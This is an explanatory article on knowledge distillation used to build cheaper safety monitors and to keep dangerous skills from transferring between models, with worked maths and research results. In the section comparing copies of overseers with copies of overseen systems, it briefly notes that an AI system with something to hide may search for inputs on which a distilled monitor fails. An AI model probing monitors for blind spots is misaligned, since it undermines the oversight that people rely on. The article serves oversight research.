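# Distilling one AI system's capabilities into another for oversight and control

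## What distillation is and why overseers use it

Distillation is a machine learning method for training one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another system, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger, slower or more capable than the student. It may be a single model, an ensemble (several models whose predictions are averaged), or a person working with models. Developers of large language models now use distillation at many stages. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) gives examples ranging from initially training small, efficient models to later improving a model's reasoning.

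In AI safety, distillation matters mainly for oversight. An overseer is the person, model, or combination of the two that judges an AI system's behaviour. Careful judgement tends to be slow and expensive, and AI systems produce far more output than such an overseer can read. If a cheap student gives nearly the same verdicts as the expensive judge, its owner can afford to judge every output instead of a small sample. A developer can also distil the system under oversight and try to keep a dangerous skill from transferring to the student.

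### What a model outputs and how training changes it

A model here is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In training, a program feeds the function an example, uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the output is from a target, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over a great many examples. Distillation takes the target from the teacher, the model being distilled, whereas ordinary training takes it from data, such as the right label for a picture or the next word of a document.

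Take a monitor, which is a model or classifier that checks another system's inputs, outputs or internal activity while it runs. Suppose this one has three possible verdicts on a user's request: allow it, refer it to a person, or block it. The last layer of the model produces one raw score for each verdict. These scores are the logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

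qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The results then lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Here are invented logits for a teacher and a half-trained student on the same request.

| Verdict | Teacher's logit | Teacher's probability | Student's logit | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 3 | 84.4% | 2 | 57.6% |
| Refer | 1 | 11.4% | 1 | 21.2% |
| Block | 0 | 4.2% | 1 | 21.2% |

Both models rank "allow" first, so anyone who compared only the top verdicts would find perfect agreement. The probabilities are still some way apart, and training needs a number for that distance. Cross-entropy supplies one. It takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to each verdict, and averages these using the target's probabilities p as weights:

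H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

A plain label puts all the target probability on one verdict. For the label "allow", the student's loss is −ln 0.576, or 0.55. For the label "block" it would be 1.55, because the student gave that verdict less probability. Against the teacher's full set of probabilities, the loss is 0.708. Even a perfect copy would have a loss of 0.524, the teacher's cross-entropy with itself (its entropy), because the teacher spreads its probability over several verdicts.

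KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, takes away that floor:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ (log pᵢ − log qᵢ) = H(p, q) − H(p)

KL(p‖q) is about 0.18 for the table, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Swapping the student and teacher changes the value to 0.25. Lowering the cross-entropy against the teacher is equivalent to lowering KL(p‖q), because the teacher's entropy does not depend on the student's weights.

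A language model works the same way, but with many more options. At each position in a text, it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) computes the KL divergence at each position and averages the results. This calculation requires the teacher's probabilities. A human teacher gives only a verdict, and some models return only text, so in those cases the student trains on the answers as ordinary labels.

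### Origins

Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil introduced the method in 2006 as "model compression". They wanted the accuracy of a large ensemble without the computation needed to run it. They passed unlabelled data through the ensemble, recorded its scores, and trained one small neural network on those scores instead of the original labels, as Ba and Caruana recount in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014). The small networks had a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters and were often just as accurate. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method distillation and made it popular in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained the new model (the student) on the full set of probabilities from the original (the teacher), known as soft targets. In one speech-recognition test, a single model classified 58.9% of short slices of audio correctly, and averaging the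 predictions of ten models raised this to 61.1%. A student the same size as one of the ten, trained on those averaged predictions, reached 60.8% with roughly a tenth of the computation needed to run the ensemble.

### Distillation and compression

The 2006 name causes some confusion because "compression" now usually means making an existing model smaller without training a new one from scratch. Pruning does this by setting some weights to zero or removing whole parts of the network. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32. In both cases, the smaller model's weights come from the original. A distilled student has its own weights, often has a different design, and learns from the teacher's outputs.

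Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, uses the term more broadly, counting pruning and quantization among the ways to distil a model. Engineers also combine pruning with distillation. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes a procedure that prunes a model step by step and uses distillation to recover the lost accuracy. The narrower usage, which excludes pruning and quantization, is worth keeping for oversight because a pruned or quantized model inherits weights that may still hold abilities its ordinary outputs do not show, while a student that starts from random weights does not inherit them.

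### Three uses in oversight

The most direct use of distillation is to replace a monitor with one that needs less computation. Language models can judge other models' outputs accurately, but *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) notes that this takes significant computation. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) distilled Llama Guard 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that reads a prompt and outputs either "safe" or a list of hazard categories. They had it label about 97,000 public prompts, then trained smaller "student" models of various sizes on the labels. On a separate, deliberately difficult test set that Llama Guard had not labelled, a student with half a billion parameters blocked nearly as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard (70.8% against 73.6%), though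 both missed more than a quarter. The student raised false alarms on 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard, a difference within the margin of error. Guard models of this kind take seconds per request on an ordinary processor, while a quantized version of the student took about an eighth of a second on a desktop processor.

Distillation can also train a single model to reproduce the judgement of a person working with AI help. For example, a company might want to check each large code change from an AI agent for hidden flaws. A reviewer working alone would miss some of them, but could reach a better verdict in an hour with an assistant model that traces what each function does, writes tests and points to odd lines. The reviewer and assistant together are the teacher. The company stores each code change with its verdict, and trains a student to give the verdict from the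 code change alone. Repeating this cycle with the student as the next assistant leads to amplification, which makes an overseer more capable by giving it several copies of a model to consult. It is doubtful whether the student can judge code well without the hour of work behind each verdict. It has neither the traces nor the tests, and may match the verdicts by relying on surface features, such as the length of the change, that happened to go with flaws in the training examples.

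A third use of distillation is to pass on only some of the teacher's skills. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then applied unlearning, which is training meant to remove a chosen capability, to its Korean. Unlearning alone mostly hides a skill, and a little further training on Korean quickly brought it back. They then trained a new student, starting from random weights, to match the unlearned model's outputs. The student kept the English, and its Korean returned much more slowly under the same further training. In a parallel experiment, the student kept addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division. The models were small and their skills were easy to separate, so these experiments demonstrate the idea more than they measure how well it would work on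 a frontier system.

### Copying the overseer and copying the overseen

Llama Guard and the assisted reviewer are overseers, so a copy of either is also an overseer. Lee and colleagues instead copied the kind of system that an overseer would watch. The technique is the same, but the criteria for success differ.

When the teacher is an overseer, the student needs high fidelity, meaning that it should give the teacher's answer as often as possible, especially on the rare inputs where something is badly wrong. Each mismatch is either a missed harm or a false alarm. A user or an AI system with something to hide may also search for inputs on which the student fails. When the teacher is the system being overseen, the student needs high fidelity on some inputs and low fidelity on others, so that it learns the useful skills but not the dangerous ones.

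Fidelity also has a drawback when the teacher is wrong, because a perfect copy makes the same mistakes as the original, as Ba and Caruana point out. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that their teacher, Llama Guard, often failed to flag personal information and marked as safe some prompts from two collections that contain only harmful ones. They were able to correct or drop those labels before training only because they knew the right answer from each prompt's source. Nobody has that knowledge for an overseer's less obvious errors, so the student learns them too.

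### Why cost matters

If a careful human judgement costs $10, an invented but plausible price, a million checks by people cost $10 million. If 10,000 judgements are enough to train a student, they cost $100,000, one per cent of that sum. The student can then do the million checks for another $1,000, at a tenth of a cent each.

More generally, suppose the teacher costs c per judgement, the student costs s per check, and training the student takes n of the teacher's judgements. Leaving aside the cost of the training run itself, N checks cost nc + Ns with the student and Nc with the teacher. The student is therefore cheaper once N exceeds nc/(c − s), which is barely more than n when s is much smaller than c. The savings also leave room to keep people involved. If the student refers the least certain one per cent of cases to a person, that adds another 10,000 judgements and another $100,000,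 and the total is still about a fiftieth of the original cost.

Time may matter more than money. At ten minutes each, a million judgements would take one person about 83 working years, and a monitor that has to answer before an action goes ahead cannot wait ten minutes. Labelling is also quick when the teacher is a model. Llama Guard labelled 97,000 prompts in about eight hours on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. At $10 each, human labels for the same prompts would have cost $970,000.

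The calculation assumes that the student's verdicts are about as good as the teacher's and that 10,000 judgements are enough, and either assumption could be wrong.

### Inexact copies and scarce, inconsistent judgements

Hinton and colleagues observe that a small student typically cannot match its teacher's probabilities exactly. A larger student can also fall short. In one of Ba and Caruana's speech experiments, the largest student had about 180 million parameters and the ensemble it copied had about 125 million, yet the student made errors on 20.0% of speech sounds and the ensemble on 18.5%. They attributed the gap to a lack of unlabelled data for the teacher to score. Over a million checks, a student that agrees with its teacher 97% of the time will differ from it on 30,000. The rate of agreement also depends on the inputs, since Boix-Adserà defines the error of a copy as the probability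 that it differs from the original on an input drawn from a given distribution. A student with a low error on everyday requests may therefore have a much higher error on rare or hostile ones.

Human judgement is the other weak point. If one output in a thousand is harmful, 10,000 judgements on randomly chosen outputs will include about ten harmful ones, which is far too few to learn from, and buying more judgements reduces the saving. People also disagree with each other and with their own earlier verdicts. If six out of ten reviewers would block a request, training on their labels with cross-entropy pushes the student towards a 60% probability of "block", whether the request was a borderline case or the other four reviewers had misread it.

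## What a student learns from a teacher's outputs

Ten reviewers who split six to four give a student something close to a probability. One reviewer gives it a single verdict, with no hint of how close the decision was. A teacher that is a model can supply much more, depending on how much access the student's developer has to it. The common training signals run roughly from richest to poorest:

| Training signal | Access it needs | What the student does not get |
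|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | The teacher's logits or probabilities on every training input | How the teacher arrived at them |
| Sampled text | Permission to send inputs and train on the replies | The other replies the teacher might have given |
| Written reasoning | Replies that include the teacher's working | The probabilities, and any computation missing from the working |
| Bare labels | One verdict per input, from a model or a person | Everything except the verdict |

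The order is loose. Written reasoning is itself sampled text, and a long worked answer can teach more than a short reply.

### Full probabilities and temperature

A teacher's small probabilities carry information that its top answer leaves out. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, an image classifier given a picture of a BMW may assign "garbage truck" a very small probability that is still many times higher than the one it assigns "carrot". A student trained on both probabilities learns something about which objects look alike. Similarly, a monitor might label two requests "allow" but give "block" a probability of 4% on one and 0.01% on the other.

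Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 when it trained only on the correct labels, and 74 when it also trained to match the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the probability the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 3s in the test set. Most of its mistakes occurred because its score for "3" was too low on every image, and adding a constant to that score raised its accuracy on 3s to 98.6%. They picked the constant using the test set, so that figure is somewhat inflated. The result suggests that a monitor could learn to recognise a kind of harm missing from its training data, provided the teacher can recognise it. But it would probably flag that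 harm too seldom until someone corrected its threshold.

When a teacher is very confident, its small probabilities may be around one in a million, and differences between them barely affect the loss. Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax, and a value above 1 makes these probabilities larger:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the teacher's logits are 5 for "allow", 3 for "refer" and 0 for "block". At temperature 1, the ordinary setting, the probabilities are 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. At temperature 2, they are 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. The ranking is the same, but "block" has nearly ten times as much weight in the loss. Teacher and student both use the higher temperature during training, and the student returns to temperature 1 afterwards.

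If the developer also has correct labels, the loss can combine the two:

L = (1 − λ) H(y, q) + λ T² H(p⁽ᵀ⁾, q⁽ᵀ⁾)

Here y is the correct label, and q gives the student's probabilities at temperature 1. p⁽ᵀ⁾ and q⁽ᵀ⁾ give the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the labels and the teacher.

The factor T² compensates for two ways in which a high temperature weakens the teacher's signal. Training follows the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each of the student's logits. Without the factor, the gradient of the teacher's term for logit zᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, with both probabilities taken at temperature T. A higher temperature shrinks this gradient through the division by T, and also by bringing the two sets of probabilities closer together. If vᵢ is the teacher's logit, there are N options, and each set of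 logits averages zero, then at high temperatures qᵢ − pᵢ is about (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT), which makes the gradient about (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²). Going from temperature 10 to 20 would cut the teacher's influence to about a quarter while leaving the labels' influence unchanged. Multiplying by T² keeps the balance between them roughly constant. The resulting gradient, about (zᵢ − vᵢ)/N, is the gradient for matching the teacher's logits directly, which is how Caruana's group had trained its students.

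The best temperature varies. In the digit experiments, every temperature above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units per layer, but with only 30 units per layer the best range was 2.5 to 4. Hinton and colleagues suggest that a very small student does better if it ignores the teacher's most negative logits, which can be noisy. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got the best language model students at temperature 1. One likely reason is that a language model's next-token probabilities are often already spread out. A monitor's verdicts may be more lopsided, which would make higher temperatures worth trying.

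### Text, reasoning and labels

Many commercial models return text but not their token probabilities. Even when the teacher is fully accessible, the student may use a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) notes that such a mismatch rules out matching the probabilities across model families.

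The usual alternative is to collect the teacher's replies and train the student to predict them. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) developed this method for machine translation. Ideally, the loss would compare the two models' probabilities for every possible translation of a sentence, but there are far too many, so the method uses only the best translation that a search through the teacher's outputs can find. On English to German, a student with 84 million parameters scored 14.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after ordinary training. It scored 15.4 when it also matched the teacher's probabilities word by word, and 18.9 when it trained on the teacher's complete translations. The teacher, with 221 million parameters, scored 17.7 with the same quick decoding and 19.5 with a slower search.

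So the student trained on the poorer signal translated better. Kim and Rush suggest this was because the small student no longer had to use capacity on translations the teacher would rarely produce. But the student did not match how the teacher spread probability across alternative translations. On average, it gave its top translation 16.9% of the probability, while the teacher gave its own only 1.3%. The student's perplexity, which is higher when a model gives less probability to real text, was 22.7, compared with 8.2 under ordinary training. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes the method as ordinary distillation with the temperature close to zero, where the top answer gets all the probability.

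That loss is more serious for a monitor than for a translator. Suppose a teacher gives "block" a probability of 40% on each of 1,000 similar requests. If the developer samples one verdict per request from the teacher's probabilities, about 400 of the labels will be "block" and the student can learn the 40%. If the developer keeps only the most likely verdict, no labels will be "block" and the student learns a probability near zero. Sampling is also an inefficient way to learn about rare verdicts, since one with a probability of 1% turns up about once in a hundred samples, while the full probabilities from a single pass would include it.

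A teacher's written reasoning gives the student the steps between question and answer. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines a reasoning trace as a sequence of intermediate steps followed by a final answer. Because these traces are useful enough to copy, the paper proposes rewriting them to defend against unauthorized distillation. The standard recipe, as Kajitsuka and colleagues describe it, has the teacher write out its reasoning on problems with known answers, discards every trace that ends in a wrong answer, and trains the student to predict both the reasoning and the answer in the remaining traces. This filtering suits mathematics, but an overseer often has no answer key, so flawed reasoning would stay in the training data.

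A bare label carries the least information, at most about 1.6 bits when there are three possible verdicts. Labels can still be enough if there are many of them, as with the 97,000 prompts that Llama Guard labelled for its students. Most human review produces only labels, though a reviewer can supply more when asked. In the code-review example, the company kept only the verdicts. If it also kept the assistant's traces, the test results and the reviewer's reasons, the student could train on written reasoning and use a stated confidence, such as "70% sure", as a rough soft target.

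### Forward and reverse KL divergence

When a student cannot match its teacher exactly, the loss partly determines which mistakes remain. KL(teacher‖student), or forward KL, averages over the options using the teacher's probabilities as weights. KL(student‖teacher), or reverse KL, uses the student's. Suppose a teacher is torn between allowing and blocking a request, and there are two possible students, one narrow and one broad:

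| | Allow | Block | Refer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Broad student | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.89 |

Training with forward KL would favour the broad student, and reverse KL the narrow one. The narrow student assigns "block" a probability of only 0.01. In forward KL, this adds 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.01), or 1.91, and the term for "allow" subtracts 0.34. In reverse KL, the "block" term has a weight of only 0.01 and hardly counts. The broad student assigns a third of its probability to "refer", which has almost no probability under the teacher. This adds 0.33 × ln(0.33/0.01), or 1.15, to reverse KL and almost nothing to forward KL.

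The narrow student would allow a request that the teacher came within a point of blocking, which for an overseer is a missed alarm. The broad student would refer some requests needlessly, which takes up someone's time. Forward KL is therefore the more natural choice when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. But if one output in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs will raise about 50 false alarms for every harmful output, and people may stop reading the alarms.

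Forward KL also does little to preserve alarms to which the teacher gives a low probability. Suppose the teacher gives "block" a probability of 1% and the student lowers it to 0.01%. Forward KL is then only 0.036, and reverse KL is 0.009. An operator who sends every request above 0.5% to a person would lose this alarm, yet the change in the loss is so small that training could easily fail to correct it. Using more training examples of this kind, or giving them more weight, would probably help more than changing the direction of the KL divergence.

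Ordinary distillation minimizes forward KL, and training on replies sampled at random from the teacher does the same on average. Kim and Rush's student models still learned to produce a narrow range of outputs, because they were trained on only the teacher's best translation of each sentence. Reverse KL averages over the student's own outputs, so minimizing it for text requires sampling from the student during training, which is called on-policy training.

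### Teacher quality and the capacity gap

A better teacher does not always produce a better student. The largest controlled study of this is that of Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, who trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' full probabilities. From these runs they derived a formula for the student's loss, meaning its cross-entropy on real text it had not seen:

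L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's number of parameters, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the data. Everything after the first L_T is the amount by which the student's loss exceeds the teacher's. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens, so a student with unlimited size and data would match the teacher.

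In the formula, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, L_T, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as good as a large one with the same loss. The formula predicted student losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than the ones used to fit it.

The formula also describes the capacity gap, the point beyond which a better teacher produces a worse student. As the teacher improves, its loss, L_T, falls, but the student's shortfall relative to the teacher grows because both factors containing L_T get larger. The student improves at first, then gets worse once the shortfall grows faster than L_T falls. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from a difference in how well the teacher and student can learn, and that a difference in size is only one case of this.

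In their experiments, the KL divergence between teacher and student rose with the teacher's ability in every case, including those where the student was still improving. This hardly matters if the aim is a good language model, but it does if the aim is to reproduce a judge's verdicts. A student distilled from a stronger judge may be more accurate and also disagree with that judge more often. The experiments measured prediction of ordinary text, so whether verdicts behave the same way is an open question.

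The study also compared distillation with ordinary training. Distillation was more efficient only if two conditions held. The student's training budget had to be below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher had to exist already or have some further use. With enough data or computation, ordinary training always caught up. A developer who would have to train a teacher just to make one student would do better to train the student directly. The teacher must also process every token the student trains on. Processing a token takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so running a teacher that needs three times the student's computation per token takes about as much computation as training the student. Overseers usually meet both conditions, because the judge they would use as a teacher already exists and its judgements are scarce. Often they also have no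 other source of labels.

In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) had earlier proposed that the best teacher is about 2.5 times the size of the student, based on experiments with models of fewer than 3 billion parameters. They later made students with 3 billion parameters. One from a 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 28.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and one from a 13-billion-parameter teacher scored 26.8%. However, each student started as a pruned copy of its own teacher, so a larger teacher also meant heavier pruning, which may explain part of the drop. Busbridge and colleagues treat this kind of linear rule as a special case that holds when each teacher's training made the best use of its computation.

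Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) also looked for a capacity gap in written reasoning in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They trained students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems, comparing long, reflective solutions with short ones, and solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests for students from the Qwen2.5 family.

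| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | Larger teacher | Smaller teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest student did better with short solutions and with the weaker teacher, while the largest did better with long solutions and with the stronger teacher. Training on a mixture of one part long solutions to four parts short raised the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 45.9.

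Li and colleagues had not reported how the students performed before distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues tested this and found that in most cases distillation had made the students worse. Much of the table may therefore compare how much distillation harmed each student. Li and colleagues had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which excludes a strong teacher's correct solutions to harder problems, one of its main advantages.

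Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which students had plenty to learn and used all of each teacher's correct answers for training. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, a capacity gap appeared in 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation helped consistently. When the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning, the gap appeared in only 2 of 10. When one teacher was much better than the other at a task, its students did better than the other's or about as well. Most of these findings come from single runs on small test sets, so results on individual tasks could easily come out differently. Even so, they suggest a sensible approach, which is to check first that distillation improves on the untrained student and, if it does, to choose the stronger teacher when the difference between teachers is large.

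### Style and capability

A student can learn to write like its teacher without learning what the teacher knows. The best-known demonstration is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), which appeared when many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's replies and claiming to have nearly equalled it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. In blind comparisons, human raters judged about 70% of the best student's replies to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

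On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter student's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on ChatGPT's outputs, while ChatGPT scored 31. The same training raised the share of the student's replies with an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. When ChatGPT used a list, the student also used one 81% of the time, up from 13%. Raters without expertise in the subject could not easily tell a confident wrong answer from a right one. The experimenters also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends. A company that judged a distilled overseer by how convincing its explanations sounded could also mistake wrong answers for right ones.

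Narrow imitation worked much better. The same model scored 27 after training on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of Natural Questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a modest amount of further training mostly draws out knowledge the student already has, and that broad imitation would need far more data or a better starting model. A monitor has a narrow task, the kind for which imitation worked better.

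Later work on reasoning shows that distillation can transfer more than style. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 learned by reinforcement learning, in which it tried problems and training strengthened whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek then trained smaller models on R1's written solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) puts the training set for several of these students at about 800,000 samples. On all five measures that DeepSeek reported, a student with 32 billion parameters outscored a model that had the same starting point but went through large-scale reinforcement learning instead. The smallest lead was 94.3 to 91.6, and the largest was 72.6 to 47.0.

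*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested whether such a student had gained new abilities or had only become more reliable at what it could already do. The test gives a model many attempts at each problem and counts the problems it solves at least once. R1's 7-billion-parameter student consistently solved more problems than its starting model, however many attempts each had. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone stayed within the range of what their starting models could solve. This does not necessarily contradict the 2023 findings, because R1's students began as stronger models and trained on hundreds of thousands of solutions, chosen mainly for reasoning. That is closer to narrow imitation than to copying assorted conversations.

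The teacher's style also transfers, and in very small students it may be most of what transfers. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that words such as "wait" and "maybe" were common in a distilled model's solutions but almost absent when a model was trained only by reinforcement learning. These words may reflect a real tendency to try other approaches. But *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) reports distilled models that repeated themselves and kept reconsidering until they reached the length limit without giving an answer.

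In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They made teachers by blending the weights of a reasoning model and a short-answer model in different proportions, then trained students on each teacher's solutions. The students picked up the length and hesitant wording of their teachers' solutions, but in 41 of 54 comparisons they scored lower than before training. Each student learned through a small set of added weights, and the researchers located a part of that set tied to the reflective style. Removing that part from the students of pure reasoning models cut words such as "wait" to at most 10% of their earlier frequency, but no such edit raised average accuracy above that of the untrained student. The training sets had at most 2,261 problems, all easy enough for the short-answer teacher to solve, so the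 students were under little pressure to learn long reasoning. A small student of a careful judge could fail in a similar way, writing long, scrupulous assessments without reaching better verdicts.

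## Training the student on its own attempts

Most of the methods described so far train the student on a fixed record of the teacher's outputs. Once trained, the student has to continue from its own outputs. A language model chooses each token based on the ones it has already written, and an agent that edits code builds on its earlier edits. If the student makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it ends up in a situation that the teacher's record doesn't cover. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from anything it trained on. Researchers call this compounding error.

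*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a program trained to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, by copying a human expert. The track floats in space and has no barriers, so the program could fall off. Training on more of the expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike, so they did not show the program how to recover from mistakes.

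### How quickly the errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had already worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the student's error rate, meaning how often its choice differs from the teacher's in the situations that arise when the teacher is in control. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

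J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

The chance that the student makes at least one mistake in T steps is at most Tε. After the first mistake, its training doesn't guarantee how it will behave, so every remaining step could add a loss of 1, for a total of at most T. Multiplying these two bounds gives T²ε.

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound T²ε is 10, out of a maximum cost of 100. If each mistake cost only the step on which it happened, the expected cost would be Tε, or 0.1. These figures are right only up to a constant factor. For instance, if the first mistake ruined every step from then on, the expected cost would be about 4.9 rather than 10, because the mistake comes halfway through on average. But the cost does grow with the square of T on some problems. At 1,000 steps and the same error rate, the bound is 1,000, the same as failing at every step.

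A monitor that gives one verdict per request has T = 1, so its errors can't compound. The problem affects overseers that work in steps, as the student in the code-review example would if it chose which files to open and which tests to write before giving its verdict.

### DAgger

The remedy of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The teacher labels the situations that the student gets itself into:

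1. The teacher does the task, and the student trains on the record.
2. The student does the task. In each situation it reaches, the teacher states what it would do there, but the student's own choice decides what happens next.
3. The developer adds these labels to the earlier data and retrains the student on all of it.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for several rounds, the developer keeps the version that performs best on validation runs.

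With enough rounds, the bound becomes

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong step can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the teacher takes over right afterwards. A teacher can steer a drifting kart back to the middle of the track, so u is small. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a database, no later step can repair the damage, so u may be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε.

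When u is 1, the main term for the 100-step task is 0.1 instead of 10. This comparison slightly favors DAgger, because ε is now the error rate in situations the student reaches, which may be harder than those the teacher reaches. If the error rate in the student's situations were 0.01, the term would be 1, still a tenth of the figure for copying.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The student almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen. Ross and colleagues also copied a near-perfect planning program that plays Super Mario Bros. The planner always jumps well before an obstacle, so a student trained only on its games often got stuck up against one. A student trained with DAgger learned to get free, because it had been stuck during training and the planner had labelled those moments.

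The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where the share of letters recognized correctly rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, the student's earlier output affects only a small part of its next input, the identity of the previous letter.

### When copying records is enough

For years the usual view was that copying records is inherently worse than asking the teacher about the student's own situations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that copying can avoid the T² penalty under certain conditions. The student must be capable of representing the teacher exactly, and it must use the same weights at every step, as language models do. The teacher must always make the same choice in the same situation. Training must use cross-entropy as its loss. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the result is then

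J(student) − J(teacher) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded runs, R is the largest possible cost of a whole run, and |Π| is the number of candidate students that training chooses among. T does not appear. If a run gets a single mark for a right or wrong answer, R is 1 and the length makes no difference. If every step can cost up to 1, R equals T and the excess cost grows in proportion to T.

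This does not contradict the earlier bound. The student and teacher go through the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. The student does worse than the teacher by at most R times that chance. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the chance is at most 0.1 and R is 100, so the bound is again 10. The older analysis kept the error rate per step fixed as the task got longer. Foster and colleagues showed that cross-entropy training limits the chance of any disagreement over the whole run, by an amount that depends on the number of runs recorded. In effect, longer runs contain more information and the error rate per step falls. They also proved that DAgger and similar methods cannot improve on this in general without further assumptions about the student.

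Distillation often breaks these conditions. A small student usually cannot represent its teacher exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) compares the trained student in that case with the best possible student in the same class of models. It proves that under any training objective in the style of next-token prediction, the trained student's error can exceed the best student's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. Language models also choose their tokens partly at random. With a random teacher, the student's shortfall in Foster's analysis shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many records instead of twice as many.

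Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied a teacher that chooses well with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise picks from some distribution of noise. The student aims to match the teacher without the noise. They proved that the number of records needed for copying grows exponentially with T. If η is 0.1 and T is 100, only about one run in 38,000 is free of noise, which suggests why. When the student is in control and the teacher only labels, a noisy label spoils one training example but does not change where the run goes next, and the number of runs needed grows only as a power of T. These proofs assume either that the developer knows what the noise looks like or that the noise-free teacher is deterministic. In tests on modular addition and school mathematics, their own variant of on-policy training did much better than copying when the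 teacher was noisy. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard version still failed at high noise in these tests.

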